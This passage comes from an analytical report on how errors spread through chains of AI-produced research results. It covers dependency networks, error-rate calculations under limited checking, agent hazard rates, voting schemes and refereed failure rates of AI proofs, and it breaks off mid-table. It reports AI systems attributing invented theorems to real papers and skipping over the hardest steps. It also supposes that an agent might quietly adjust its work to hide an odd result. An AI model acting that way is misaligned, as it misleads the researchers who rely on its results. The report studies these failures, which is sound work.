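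A more careful estimate gives the nth result about 2.1√n ancestors, or about 70 for the 1,200th result and 230 for the 12,000th. With three parents per result, the numbers are about 180 and 850. A tenfold increase in output adds about two links to a typical path but multiplies the number of ancestors by three to five. The longest path also gets longer when results have more parents, but it still grows only with ln n. These figures are averages, and individual results differ a good deal. Janson proved in *Ancestries in random d-DAGs* (2026) that the number of ancestors, after rescaling, follows a power of a gamma distribution, so it doesn't converge to its average even in very large networks.

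An end-to-end check of a result screens off the unchecked results behind it. If each result has two parents and a share c of results is checked, an unchecked result has 2 × (1 − c) unchecked parents on average. At c = 0.8 that is 0.4, so chains of unchecked results soon end, and a new result has about 0.7 unchecked ancestors that no check screens off. At c = 0.08 it is 1.84, so the chains keep branching, and the 12,000th result has about 150 such ancestors. In the tree where each result has one parent, the same drop in checking lengthened the average run of unchecked ancestors only from 0.25 to 6.

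With d parents per result, the turning point is c = 1 − 1/d, which is 1/2 for two parents and 2/3 for three. Fields whose results rest on many others therefore need to check a larger share of them to stay above it. This half of the calculation seems more worrying to me, since the problem can arise without long chains.

 

All of this assumes that every ancestor is essential. Park's scheme records whether a proof needs all its inputs together or whether each input belongs to a different proof of the same statement. An error in a jointly needed input carries over to the result, but if there are two independent proofs and one contains an error, the result still stands as long as the other proof holds.

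### What real dependency graphs look like

The best records come from Lean, because the program logs every premise that a proof uses. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) mapped mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, as of February 2026. The library had 308,129 declarations (theorems, definitions and the like), and each used about 27 others on average. The declarations formed only 84 layers of dependency, and 44.8% of the theorems were not used by any other declaration.

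Mathlib is therefore very wide and fairly shallow, with a few hubs. One of the most used declarations, which says that everything equals itself, is used directly by 69,580 others, while well-known results such as the Chinese remainder theorem are not among the hundred most used.

Research projects in Lean depend on mathlib more than on each other. *TheoremGraph* (2026) covers 25 Lean libraries with 388,105 declarations, 90.5% of which are in mathlib. Most of the smaller libraries' dependencies are also in mathlib. This keeps unchecked chains short, since each project builds on a library that Lean has already checked.

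Depths are distributed differently in a large project built by AI agents. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes agents that translated the proofs of two major theorems about finite groups from textbooks and papers into Lean. Outside mathlib, one of these theorems depends on a network of 30,298 declarations with about six links each. The median declaration has a depth of 2, but the 95th percentile is 169 and the final theorem has a depth of 458.

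A random recursive tree of that size would have a typical depth of about 10 and a greatest depth of about 28. The random model therefore overestimates the median depth and underestimates the greatest depth. Having six parents instead of one explains part of the extra depth at the top, but it makes the shallow median more surprising. Most of the declarations are near the bottom, and a thin chain supports the final theorem. Between depths 342 and 360 there is exactly one declaration at each level, so an error in any of them could carry up to the final theorem.

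The AI agents split hard proofs into many helper lemmas, and Park shows that breaking an argument into smaller steps can change its depth. The figures of 458 and 84 are therefore not enough to conclude that AI agents build deeper chains than people do. Nobody seems to have measured a human formalisation of the same theorem in the same way.

Lean has checked every proof in this network, so the 458 links contain no unchecked proof steps. But Lean can't check that a definition matches the textbook, and the workflow relied mostly on a language model to compare the two. The most used definition has 6,016 direct users, so a mistranslation there would have spread widely at a depth of only one.

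The project also turned up errors in its sources, including one that did not invalidate the result built on it. A lemma in a book by Peterfalvi is false as stated because it omits the condition that a certain number is odd. Where the book uses the lemma, the number is already known to be odd, so the theorem that depends on it stands.

### Reliance among the OpenAI manuscripts

The chains in OpenAI's October release are much shallower, at least in the part someone has examined. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) checks whether 38 of the release's 372 families depend on other OpenAI papers. Two clearly do. In several more, a companion paper depends on the main paper of its own family, and most of the rest stand alone. The family on the Hodge conjecture, which is close in subject to the withdrawn manuscripts, does not cite them.

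One of the two exceptions is a claimed proof that no program can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. It relies on another OpenAI result in number theory, and neither has a Lean proof. For the family behind that second result, Xie lists an unrefereed preprint from August 2026 as an outside dependency. If the main argument needs the preprint, the claim about equations has an unchecked depth of at least two, and one of those links is outside the release, so an OpenAI audit might not cover it.

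AI assigned these labels by reading the manuscripts, without fully tracing each proof, and Xie chose the families because their problems are famous. Less famous families, many of which improve existing bounds, might depend on one another more. OpenAI's choice of problems probably explains much of the pattern anyway, since a model working through thousands of separate questions would rarely need its earlier answers.

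Agents that stay on one problem produce denser networks. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Ansatz, a system in which agents store each claim that a language-model verifier accepts, together with its premises. The agents accumulated 5,013 accepted claims on ten research problems, 4,102 of them on one problem that they only partly solved. When the system revokes a claim, it also removes everything that lists the claim as a premise. An agent must prove a claim from another project again before using it. This rule stops chains from extending from one project to another, although a second proof by a similar model may repeat the original mistake.

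AI-written proofs also seem to reuse less of their own material. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with mathlib and estimates how much shorter each proof would be if every repeated piece were proved once and then reused. OpenAI's proofs achieve 31% of the possible saving, compared with 73% for mathlib's. The measure covers repetition within proofs, so it is only indirect evidence about how much papers rely on each other. But when work derives the same thing many times, less of it depends on any one derivation, so a single error affects less of it.

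### Why a citation is often not a dependency

Most of science has no equivalent of Lean's log, and the citation network is a poor substitute. In Park's scheme, a link from one statement to another means that the argument uses it, and citations belong to a separate category. Xie's table has several examples of the difference. One OpenAI manuscript cites a paper on a related estimate but never uses it. Another cites competing preprints only for comparison. A third cites an earlier OpenAI paper for a lemma that comes from a different group's work, so the dependency exists but the citation points to the wrong source.

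A citation also refers to a whole paper, though the argument may need only one lemma from it. Suppose paper A uses a lemma from paper B, and a different section of B uses a theorem from paper C. The citation chain from A has two links, but the lemma does not depend on C, so the chain of dependence has only one.

Software has the same problem. Package managers such as npm and PyPI record which package requires which, but a package may use only a small part of a package it requires. Li and colleagues measured the Mathlib library by both files and declarations. A file typically uses 1.6% of the declarations in a file it imports. The longest chain of imports has 153 links, almost twice the number of layers among the declarations, so counting whole files exaggerates the library's depth. Citations between papers probably exaggerate depth in much the same way.

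Citations can also miss dependencies. In mathlib, 74.2% of the links between declarations don't appear in the source code, because Lean fills them in automatically. Researchers similarly rely on standard software, shared datasets and facts taken for granted in their field without always citing them. When a journal retracts a paper, the list of papers that cite it includes many that never needed its findings and leaves out some that did. Somebody has to read each citing paper to find which conclusions depend on the retracted claim, and this takes time from the same people who check results.

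## Does a lower error rate per step make up for a longer chain?

A lower error rate per step makes up for a longer chain if the rate falls about as fast as the chain grows. Suppose each result in a chain builds on the one before, and agents derive each one wrongly with probability e, independently of the others. The last result in a chain of d results is sound when every derivation in the chain is right, which has probability (1 − e)^d. At an error rate of 5%, the last result in a chain of five is sound 77% of the time. Agents with an error rate of 1% can build a chain of 25 with about the same reliability (78%), but at a chain of 50 the figure drops to 61%.

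For small error rates, the chance that the whole chain is correct, (1 − e)^d, is close to exp(−e × d), so it depends almost entirely on the product of the error rate and the chain length. Cutting the error rate to a fifth therefore offsets making the chain five times as long. The chance that the whole chain is correct falls to 50% after about 14 results at a 5% error rate, 69 at 1% and 693 at 0.1%. These error rates are illustrative assumptions, like those in the calculations about the research group.

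### Adding checks

If checkers run step checks on a share c of the results and fix whatever they find, the probability that a result contains an uncorrected mistake is e(1 − c), where e is the error rate per step. The group with 100 results a month has c = 0.8, so an error rate of 5% leaves 1% of results wrong. The group with 1,000 a month has c = 0.08, so an error rate of 1% leaves 0.92% wrong. The lower error rate almost exactly offsets the reduced checking, so the chance that a whole chain is sound depends mainly on its length. Ten results in a row are all sound about 90% of the time in either group. In the second group, a line of work with a two-day cycle produces 180 results in a year, and they are all sound only 19% of the time.

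End-to-end checks do better because they also catch inherited errors. Let q be the probability that a new result is unsound when it appears. The result beneath it was unsound with the same probability q, and stays so only if no check reached it, so the new result inherits an error with probability q(1 − c). It is sound if it inherits nothing and its own derivation is right:

1 − q = (1 − e) × (1 − q(1 − c))

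Solving for q gives

q = e / (c + e − ce)

| Error rate per step | Checked share | Unsound share of new results |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 | 6% |
| 5% | 0.08 | 40% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 11% |
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 6% |

This share levels off as the chain grows, because each check stops earlier errors from carrying forward. In the third row, it takes about 25 links to get most of the way to its limit of 11%.

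The group that moved to 1,000 results a month went from the first row to the second. If its agents make a fifth as many mistakes, it reaches the third row, which is still nearly twice as bad as where it started. Getting back to 6% takes a tenfold cut in the error rate. When e is small compared with c, the formula is close to e/c, which equals e × R/V because c is V/R. So if checking capacity stays fixed, a group that produces ten times as many results needs about a tenth of the error rate to stay at the same level.

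### More agents or faster agents

The rule of a tenth applies to long chains. When each result builds on a randomly chosen earlier one, chain length grows only with the logarithm of output. Increasing output from 1,200 results to 12,000 lengthens the typical chain from eight results to ten, counting the newest. If nobody checked any results in either case, lowering the error rate from 5% to 4% would make up for the longer chain.

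But the group also lost most of its checking, which has a larger effect than the two extra links. With end-to-end checks on 8% of results instead of 80%, the error rate in the ten-result chain has to fall to about 0.9% to keep the unsound share at 6%. That is still easier to reach than the 0.5% that a long chain needs.

Results with two parents fall in between. Their number of ancestors grows with the square root of output, from about 70 to 230, so without checks the error rate per step has to fall to a little under a third of its original value to make up for the longer chain.

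A longer chain is hardest to offset when output rises because each line of work moves faster. If agents shorten the cycle time tenfold, the chain gets ten times as long in the same period, and the error rate has to fall tenfold to keep the chain as reliable. A checking lag makes this worse. With a one-year cycle and a six-month lag, every result is checked before anyone builds on it, so at an error rate of 5%, a new result is unsound 5% of the time. With a two-day cycle and the same lag, a new result has about 91 unchecked ones beneath it. To keep the unsound share at 5%, the agents would need an error rate of 0.06%, about ninety times lower. Even that is enough only if a correction reaches everything already built on the corrected result. Otherwise the newest work still rests on the wrong version.

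### The share of wrong results and their number

At an error rate of 5%, the slower group produces about 6 unsound results a month out of 100. At 0.5%, the faster group has the same share of unsound results but produces 59 a month. The monthly number is roughly e × R²/V, where e is the error rate, R is output and V is checking capacity, so with fixed checking capacity it grows with the square of output. Keeping the faster group to six a month would require an error rate of about 0.05%, a hundredth of the slower group's.

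Someone choosing a result to build on cares about the share of results that are wrong, and may be happy with the faster group, which also produces about 940 sound results a month instead of 94. The number of wrong results matters more to people who have to find and clean up the errors, and to anyone worried that a single bad result could do great harm.

Both figures describe results as they appear, before their own check. After the checks, the faster group compares less well. Checks repair four fifths of the slower group's unsound results, so about 1.2% of its output stays unsound. The faster group, with an error rate of 0.5%, is left with 5.4%. Getting that down to 1.2% would take an error rate of about 0.11%, one forty-sixth of the original 5%. The unchecked stock also grew 46 times as fast after the switch to agents. The two factors match exactly because, for a fixed remaining share of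 unsound results, the error rate has to fall in proportion to c/(1 − c), the number of checks per unchecked result.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

So far this report has assumed that every step has the same chance of going wrong. METR's time horizons offer a partial test of that assumption. Mo's projection used the 50% horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The 80% horizon is the length it completes four times out of five.

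Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. This constant hazard rate gives the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. The chance of success falls exponentially with task length, so the agent's 50% horizon is its half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Under this model, an agent with a half-life of 12 hours would have an error rate of 16% on results that take a person three hours. To get that down to 1%, it would need a half-life of about 207 hours.

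The model predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and anyone can check this prediction.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate (predicted) | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (METR's earlier task suite) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (newer suite) | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
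| Claude Opus 4.6, adjusted for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 |

Ord knew only the Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures, from METR, and thought 0.25 close enough given the noise. The Opus 4.5 pair comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from a March 2026 METR note on how its modelling choices affect the results. The 1 h 10 min is calculated from METR's remark that the adjusted value is 9% higher. The paper that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that 80% horizons are generally a quarter to a sixth of 50% horizons.

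All of these fall short of 0.32. If Opus 4.5 had a constant hazard rate and a half-life of 4 h 49 min, it would complete 27-minute tasks 94% of the time. It completed 80%, so it failed about three times as often as the half-life implies. Since a research chain consists of many fairly short steps, a headline horizon of five or twelve hours makes agents look more reliable per step than they are.

Part of the shortfall comes from the measurement. The curve that METR fits to its data allows almost no failures on very easy tasks, so when a model does fail a few, the whole curve flattens, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, making the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon a little over 0.2. Noise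 in the task lengths also lowers 80% horizons. This noise is large, since METR estimates that 80% of its lengths are within a factor of four of the truth. After adjusting for it with several methods, with and without the public tasks, METR gets ratios between 0.17 and 0.23 for Opus 4.6.

The uncertainty on each figure is also large. METR (2026) reported that the upper bound for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite and 2.3 times on the new one. It also reported that only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human completion times. Still, the gap is in the same direction for each of these models, so a constant hazard rate across METR's tasks looks unlikely.

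Ord has since given up the assumption of a constant hazard rate. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter lets the rate fall or rise as a task goes on. A value of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower value means a falling one. The estimates were below 1 for every model, and Ord accepted the conclusion in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The estimates for agents cluster around 0.6, against 0.37 for humans. A value of 0.6 predicts a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons, much closer to the measured ratios.

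If failures really become rarer as work proceeds, long chains succeed more often than (1 − e)^d suggests. But the fitted curves are weak evidence for that, because the tasks may differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of ten hours and the other half have one of thirty minutes, with a constant hazard rate within each half. An agent's 50% horizon on the mixture is about 97 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20, a ratio of 0.21. The hazard rate seems to fall with length only because the longer tasks the agent completes are nearly all from the easier half. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

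Real tasks do seem to differ like this. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of the kind METR fits cannot rule out a hazard rate that rises within tasks, however precisely the curve is measured. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If two runs nearly always agree, most of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between tasks rather than luck within a task. Using METR's published runs, Zhao finds no good evidence of a falling rate for any model, and some evidence of a rising one for the five strongest models on the older suite. On the newer suite, the result depends on which tasks are included.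 When only the tasks that people were timed on are included, none of the ten strongest models shows a clear rise.

Zhao acknowledges that the analysis treats a long task as a short one that keeps going, although METR has never run the same task at two lengths. The analysis also assumes that separate runs are independent, and the test of that assumption has little power. Zhao also discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, but reports having personally checked the proofs and results. It seems we can't tell from METR's data whether errors within a single piece of work compound faster or slower than the simple formula predicts.

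For research chains, variation in error rate between lines of work may matter more. Suppose half of the group's lines have an error rate of zero and the other half have 10%. The average is 5%, so (1 − e)^d would give a chain of 50 results an 8% chance of being sound. But half the chains are sound and nearly all the others are wrong. A few end-to-end checks in each line would soon show which error rate it has, but the same checks would reveal much less if every line had a 5% error rate.

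Experiments that directly lengthen the task give mixed results. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds, across 10,664 agent runs, that a geometric curve, the same form as (1 − e)^d, fits best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success follows a threshold, and strong models stay almost perfect up to a certain length, then fail abruptly. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar sudden drop on long repetitive tasks, typically after 10 to 300 items, because errors accumulate faster than they would if they were independent. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) explains errors of this type as the result of many small inaccuracies in a model's internal calculations that add up until they cross a threshold.

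These cliffs occur within a single run, where everything the model has written so far affects what it writes next. A chain of research results usually spans many separate runs, each of which passes on a written claim rather than its whole history. Errors are probably closer to independent between runs, although runs of the same model can still share a misconception.

### Spending better agents on longer tasks

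Ord's half-life also shows why better agents may not bring a lower error rate. Under a constant hazard rate, an agent whose half-life doubles can do the same tasks with half the error rate, or tasks twice as long with the same error rate. People who use each improvement to hand over bigger tasks don't reduce e, but they need fewer links for the same amount of work. On this model, the chain is then as reliable as if they had kept the tasks the same size and reduced e, because its reliability depends only on the total unchecked work beneath a result, in human hours, divided by the agent's half-life.

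Suppose the group keeps its tasks the same size and lets the error rate fall instead, starting from 5%. Output starts at 100 results a month and doubles every six months, while the group still makes 80 end-to-end checks a month. After three years, output is 6,400 a month and c is 0.0125. The unsound share of new results in long chains starts at 6%. The table gives this share for each of the two doubling times that Mo reports for the length of task agents can complete.

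| Task length doubles every | If the hazard rate is constant | If the shape parameter is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 10% | 33% |
| 4 months | 0.8% | 9% |

In the last column, each doubling of the horizon cuts the error rate on a short task by only about a third, whereas a constant hazard rate would halve it. The smaller reduction follows from Ord's observation that the shape parameter has hardly changed as models improved. The calculation only needs the average error rate on tasks of a given size, so it doesn't matter whether the shape reflects what happens within tasks or differences between them.

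In two of the four cases, the error rate falls roughly as fast as output grows. It falls much faster only if the horizon doubles every four months and the hazard rate is constant, and the evidence against a constant rate makes that case the least likely of the four. The table also depends on the assumed growth in output, which was much slower at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

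An error rate of 1% per result means 99% reliability, and nobody has a good estimate of the longest task agents can do that reliably. Putting Opus 4.6's two horizons into METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. The noise-adjusted pair gives a little over a minute, and a constant hazard rate with a 12-hour half-life gives ten minutes. Ord points out that the Weibull curve gives 99% horizons one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that the data aren't enough to tell which curve is right. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because estimating them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

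Its tasks also come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026), a note on the measure's limitations, reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use. An error rate measured on coding tasks may therefore be a poor guide to laboratory work, where an agent has to read instruments.

### Errors that break nothing

The formula (1 − e)^d assumes that any mistake invalidates every result that depends on it, but many mistakes are harmless. The agents in *FormaTheoria*, for example, found a false lemma in a textbook, but it was true in the only case the book needed. Taken literally, the formula would imply that most of science is unsound. With two parents per result and no checks, the 1,200th result has about 70 ancestors, and at an error rate of 5% it would have less than a 3% chance of being sound.

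*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) responds to an argument by Yann LeCun and others that language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, are almost certain to go wrong in long outputs if each token has even a 1% chance of error. The paper argues that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that errors in the rest become rarer as the text grows. The exponent in its formula is the number of these key tokens, not the total number of tokens. If that number grows slowly enough with length, or stops growing, reliability falls far more slowly than the simple formula predicts.

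The argument depends mostly on that last condition, and the evidence for it is thin. Arbuzov and colleagues predict that the key tokens are a small and stable fraction of the text, and support this with figures from other researchers' studies. If the fraction is stable, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, so the decay is still exponential, just slower. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the quantities in the formula together on one benchmark. They also leave the connection between tokens and reasoning steps to future work, and research results are even further removed from tokens.

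Similarly, if only one mistake in five damages later work in a chain of results, the effective error rate is 1% instead of 5%, and every unsound share in the earlier tables gets smaller. But the relative rule is almost unchanged, because a chain ten times as long still needs about a tenth of the error rate to keep the unsound share the same. The rule fails only if the fraction of mistakes that matter falls as chains get longer. This might happen in fields where later work uses only the broad outlines of earlier results. It seems less likely in mathematics, where one wrong sign invalidated the withdrawn OpenAI manuscripts.

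### Errors that come to light in use

Building on a wrong result sometimes exposes it. A chemist who distils a solvent at what should be its boiling point will notice if it doesn't boil. Suppose that whoever builds on an unsound result has a 10% chance of spotting the problem and fixing it first. Each use then works like an extra end-to-end check. In the formula, c becomes 1 − (1 − c)(1 − 0.1), which raises it from 0.08 to 0.172. At an error rate of 1%, the unsound share drops from 11% to 5.5%.

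This is the most serious objection to the rule of a tenth. Expert checks are limited by the hours experts have, but results get used anyway, so detection by use grows with output. If V stayed fixed while R grew without limit, the unsound share would level off at about 9% at this error rate instead of heading towards 100%. For a given chance of detection, a lower error rate then reduces the unsound share however much output grows.

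The 10% figure is a guess, and the chance surely varies a lot. Code that crashes shows its faults at once. The boiling point error would go unnoticed through both the column design and the cost estimate, since neither involves heating any solvent, until somebody built the column. Errors are less likely to be exposed in chains that stay on paper or inside a computer for many steps, and agents can lengthen those chains fastest. An agent that gets an odd number may also adjust its own work to fit, which hides the error.

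### Voting on every step

A group can also lower the error rate by having several agents do each step and comparing their answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone usually fail beyond five or six disks.

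MAKER gives each move to a fresh agent that sees only the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. Several agents answer independently, and the system accepts the first answer to get three votes ahead of any other. It also throws out answers that are too long or badly formatted, because confused agents tend to produce both. MAKER completed all the moves without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model.

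If an agent is right with probability p and all the wrong agents agree on one alternative, an answer that leads by k votes is right with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). When agents err 1% of the time, a three-vote lead reduces the error rate to about one in a million, and a four-vote lead to about one in a hundred million. For a 90% chance of finishing with no errors, 1,000 steps need a lead of two votes, a million steps need four and a billion need five. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so if these conditions hold, a modest number of extra votes per step can lower the error rate enough to make up for any increase in chain length.

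*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. In its model, cross-checks within the network can hold errors near zero at any depth. The paper leaves out debate between agents, though, because a debater can be both persuasive and confidently wrong.

Voting might help the research group even if it removes only some of the errors. Suppose agents err 1% of the time, half of their errors come from blind spots that every copy of the model shares, and voting removes the other half. If each result then takes three times the computing, the same budget produces about 333 results a month instead of 1,000, and 80 end-to-end checks cover 24% of them. The unsound share of new results falls from 11% to about 2%. Part of this drop comes from making fewer mistakes and part from producing fewer results.

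Towers of Hanoi is a very favorable case because the agents had the strategy from the start, every move had exactly one right answer, and a program could compare answers character by character. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish between carrying out a plan and coming up with one, and present only preliminary experiments on the latter. In research, the next step is often unclear, and two sound analyses of the same data may not match word for word.

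Voting also needs errors that differ between agents. The puzzle mostly met this condition. In two separate runs over 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong both times. Yet one move in the full solution took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason, and before the system discarded suspect answers, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than chance would predict. If the model consistently got one move in a thousand wrong, voting would confirm those errors and the full solution would almost certainly fail. At the same rate, a research chain of 180 results would avoid such errors 84% of the time, which may be tolerable.

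A shared premise defeats voting altogether, because agents that all start from 82 °C will agree on the same unsound column design.

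## How often are AI-produced results wrong?

The error rates in the calculations so far (5%, 1% and 0.5%) were assumptions, and most measured rates are higher. In October 2026, expert referees graded AI systems' proofs of hard research problems and failed 10% of the proofs from one of the two best systems and 30% from the other. A search through recent mathematics papers, most of them probably written by people, found that 1.5% to 6% had a serious error in a main theorem. These studies differ in what they count as one result, who judges it and how serious a mistake must be to make it wrong.

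### Proofs that experts refereed

The most careful measurements come from First Proof, a series of tests that use problems mathematicians have solved in their research but not published. An AI system therefore can't look up the answer, and the person who set the problem already has a proof to compare with. Each answer counts as one result.

The first round, in February 2026, was informal. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the organisers' trials produced confident proofs for all ten problems, two of which were correct. OpenAI tried the same problems with an unreleased model, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought six of the ten proofs were probably right. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the count to five, because the company now believed its proof for the second problem was wrong.

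A lab that publishes every proof it believes is correct would have released six proofs, one of them wrong, for an error rate of 17%. The rate may be higher for an agent working alone, because OpenAI's staff suggested strategies to retry and sometimes picked the best of several attempts. The organisers also found some of the solutions from this round nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department.

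*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes a stricter round in June. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, without human help, and about thirty specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written which. One system lost an answer to a server error, which left 39. The editors' decisions add up to 17 passes (essentially flawless, or needing minor revisions), 3 calls for major revisions and 19 rejections, so 56% of the answers failed.

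A third round in October tested five systems on ten new problems. Three of the systems were harnesses from outside teams, which are programs that call AI models many times and combine their outputs. Jiang and colleagues list the scores.

| System | Round | Answers that passed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' trials | February | 2 of 10 | 80% |
| Momus (Princeton) | June | 1 of 10 | 90% |
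| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | June | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | June | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| ProofCouncil | June | 6 of 9 | 33% |
| Humanize | October | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| MerLean | October | 4 of 10 | 60% |
| Siege (Anthropic) | October | 3 of 5 | 40% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 7 of 10 | 30% |
| ProofCouncil | October | 9 of 10 | 10% |

With only ten problems, one failure is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

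At least four of the 22 failed answers in June were openly presented as incomplete proofs, so they were not wrong results that anyone would build on. Leaving them out still gives 18 failures among 35 answers. In October the organisers gave negative marks for wrong proofs and zero for blanks, to encourage systems to leave problems blank rather than submit wrong proofs. Siege left five problems blank and got three of the other five right. Answers that pass may also contain minor errors that are easy to correct, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

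ProofCouncil, MerLean and the plain GPT-6 Astra entry all used the same model, but their failure rates were 10%, 60% and 30%, respectively. The error rate therefore depends on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. First Proof (2026) puts the cost of ten answers at $36 for Astra and $1,888 for ProofCouncil, so on the same budget ProofCouncil produces about one-fiftieth as many results.

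First Proof probably overstates e for everyday work, because the organisers chose problems that need an unusual idea. In June, none of the models they tried beforehand solved any of the ten problems. But every problem also had a fairly short proof that somebody had already found, which isn't guaranteed for an open question. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia went through 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved four on its own. This success rate doesn't show how many of the other 696 attempts ended in a wrong proof and how many in no proof.

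*LemmaBench* (2026) tests models on lemmas (minor theorems used to prove a larger one) from new preprints, with one attempt at each. In February 2026, the best model, GPT-5, proved 106 of 358 lemmas correctly, so about 70% of its attempts failed. These results come from GPT-5's own grading. It was the strictest of the three models that graded the proofs, but a model may overlook the mistakes it tends to make. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so this failure rate is best read as an upper limit for newer models.

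### How the proofs failed

The June referees noticed that AI systems often wrote out the routine parts of an argument in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest step. Sometimes the systems attributed that step to "standard arguments" or to a paper that doesn't contain it.

The clearest case is ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to a problem in metric geometry set by Larry Guth. It quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and deduced the answer in a few lines. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem. Checking each step of the deduction would not reveal the error, because the deduction is valid if the quoted theorem is true. Only someone who opened the cited paper or knew it well would notice that the theorem was missing.

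Other failures were less blatant. One answer to a problem about random processes cited a real result but claimed it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere (outside a set of probability zero). The referees thought a non-expert would struggle to identify the mistake. In another answer, the missing "fact" is probably true, and the referees spent a lot of time working out how one might prove it.

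Flawed proofs tend to contain more than one error. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned part of the June material into a test for automatic checkers and located 24 errors in 13 flawed proofs, an average of nearly two each. If a checker stops at the first mistake and the author repairs only that one, the proof may still be wrong.

### A mistake in every paper, but no lost theorem

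Results that a lab has screened before release should have a lower error rate than raw attempts. The best evidence on screened results comes from the developers of a checking tool. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, in which one AI agent proposes possible errors in a proof and another decides whether each is real and serious. The paper reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that claimed to solve central problems in their areas. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions remained valid after revision.

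Nie and colleagues have an interest in their tool finding errors, and they don't name the experts. Still, their finding shows that e depends heavily on what counts as an error. It is eleven out of eleven if any nontrivial mistake counts and zero if only the loss of a paper's main conclusion counts, though a sample of eleven can't rule out a true rate as high as 24% for the latter.

Which count matters depends on what later work uses. A repairable slip in a proof does not affect work that needs only the main theorem, but it may affect work that borrows an intermediate construction, as happened with two of the manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October.

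An AI judge can't reliably measure a very low error rate. In tests on research-level proofs with smaller models, OSVerify rejects about 60% of wrong proofs when its developers limit it to rejecting 5% of correct ones. If 10% of the proofs were wrong, such a judge would flag 10.5% of them, 6 points from real errors and 4.5 from false alarms. If only 1% were wrong, it would still flag 5.6%. Unless people checked the flagged proofs, a tenfold drop in the error rate would look like a drop of about half.

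The share of accepted proofs that are wrong also depends on how hard the problems are. Suppose an agent wrote one proof for each of 700 open problems and only four were right. The same judge would reject about 418 of the 696 wrong proofs and pass the other 278, probably along with all four correct ones. About 99% of the proofs that passed would be wrong. (Both calculations are illustrations, not results from a study.) A lab that tries thousands of open problems therefore needs a far stricter filter than one that works on problems its agents usually solve.

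### False theorems in recent mathematics papers

Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich who leads the ProofCouncil team, reports a much larger search in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of papers on arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, and look for explicit counterexamples. They then verified each counterexample and sorted it by severity.

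| Worst finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
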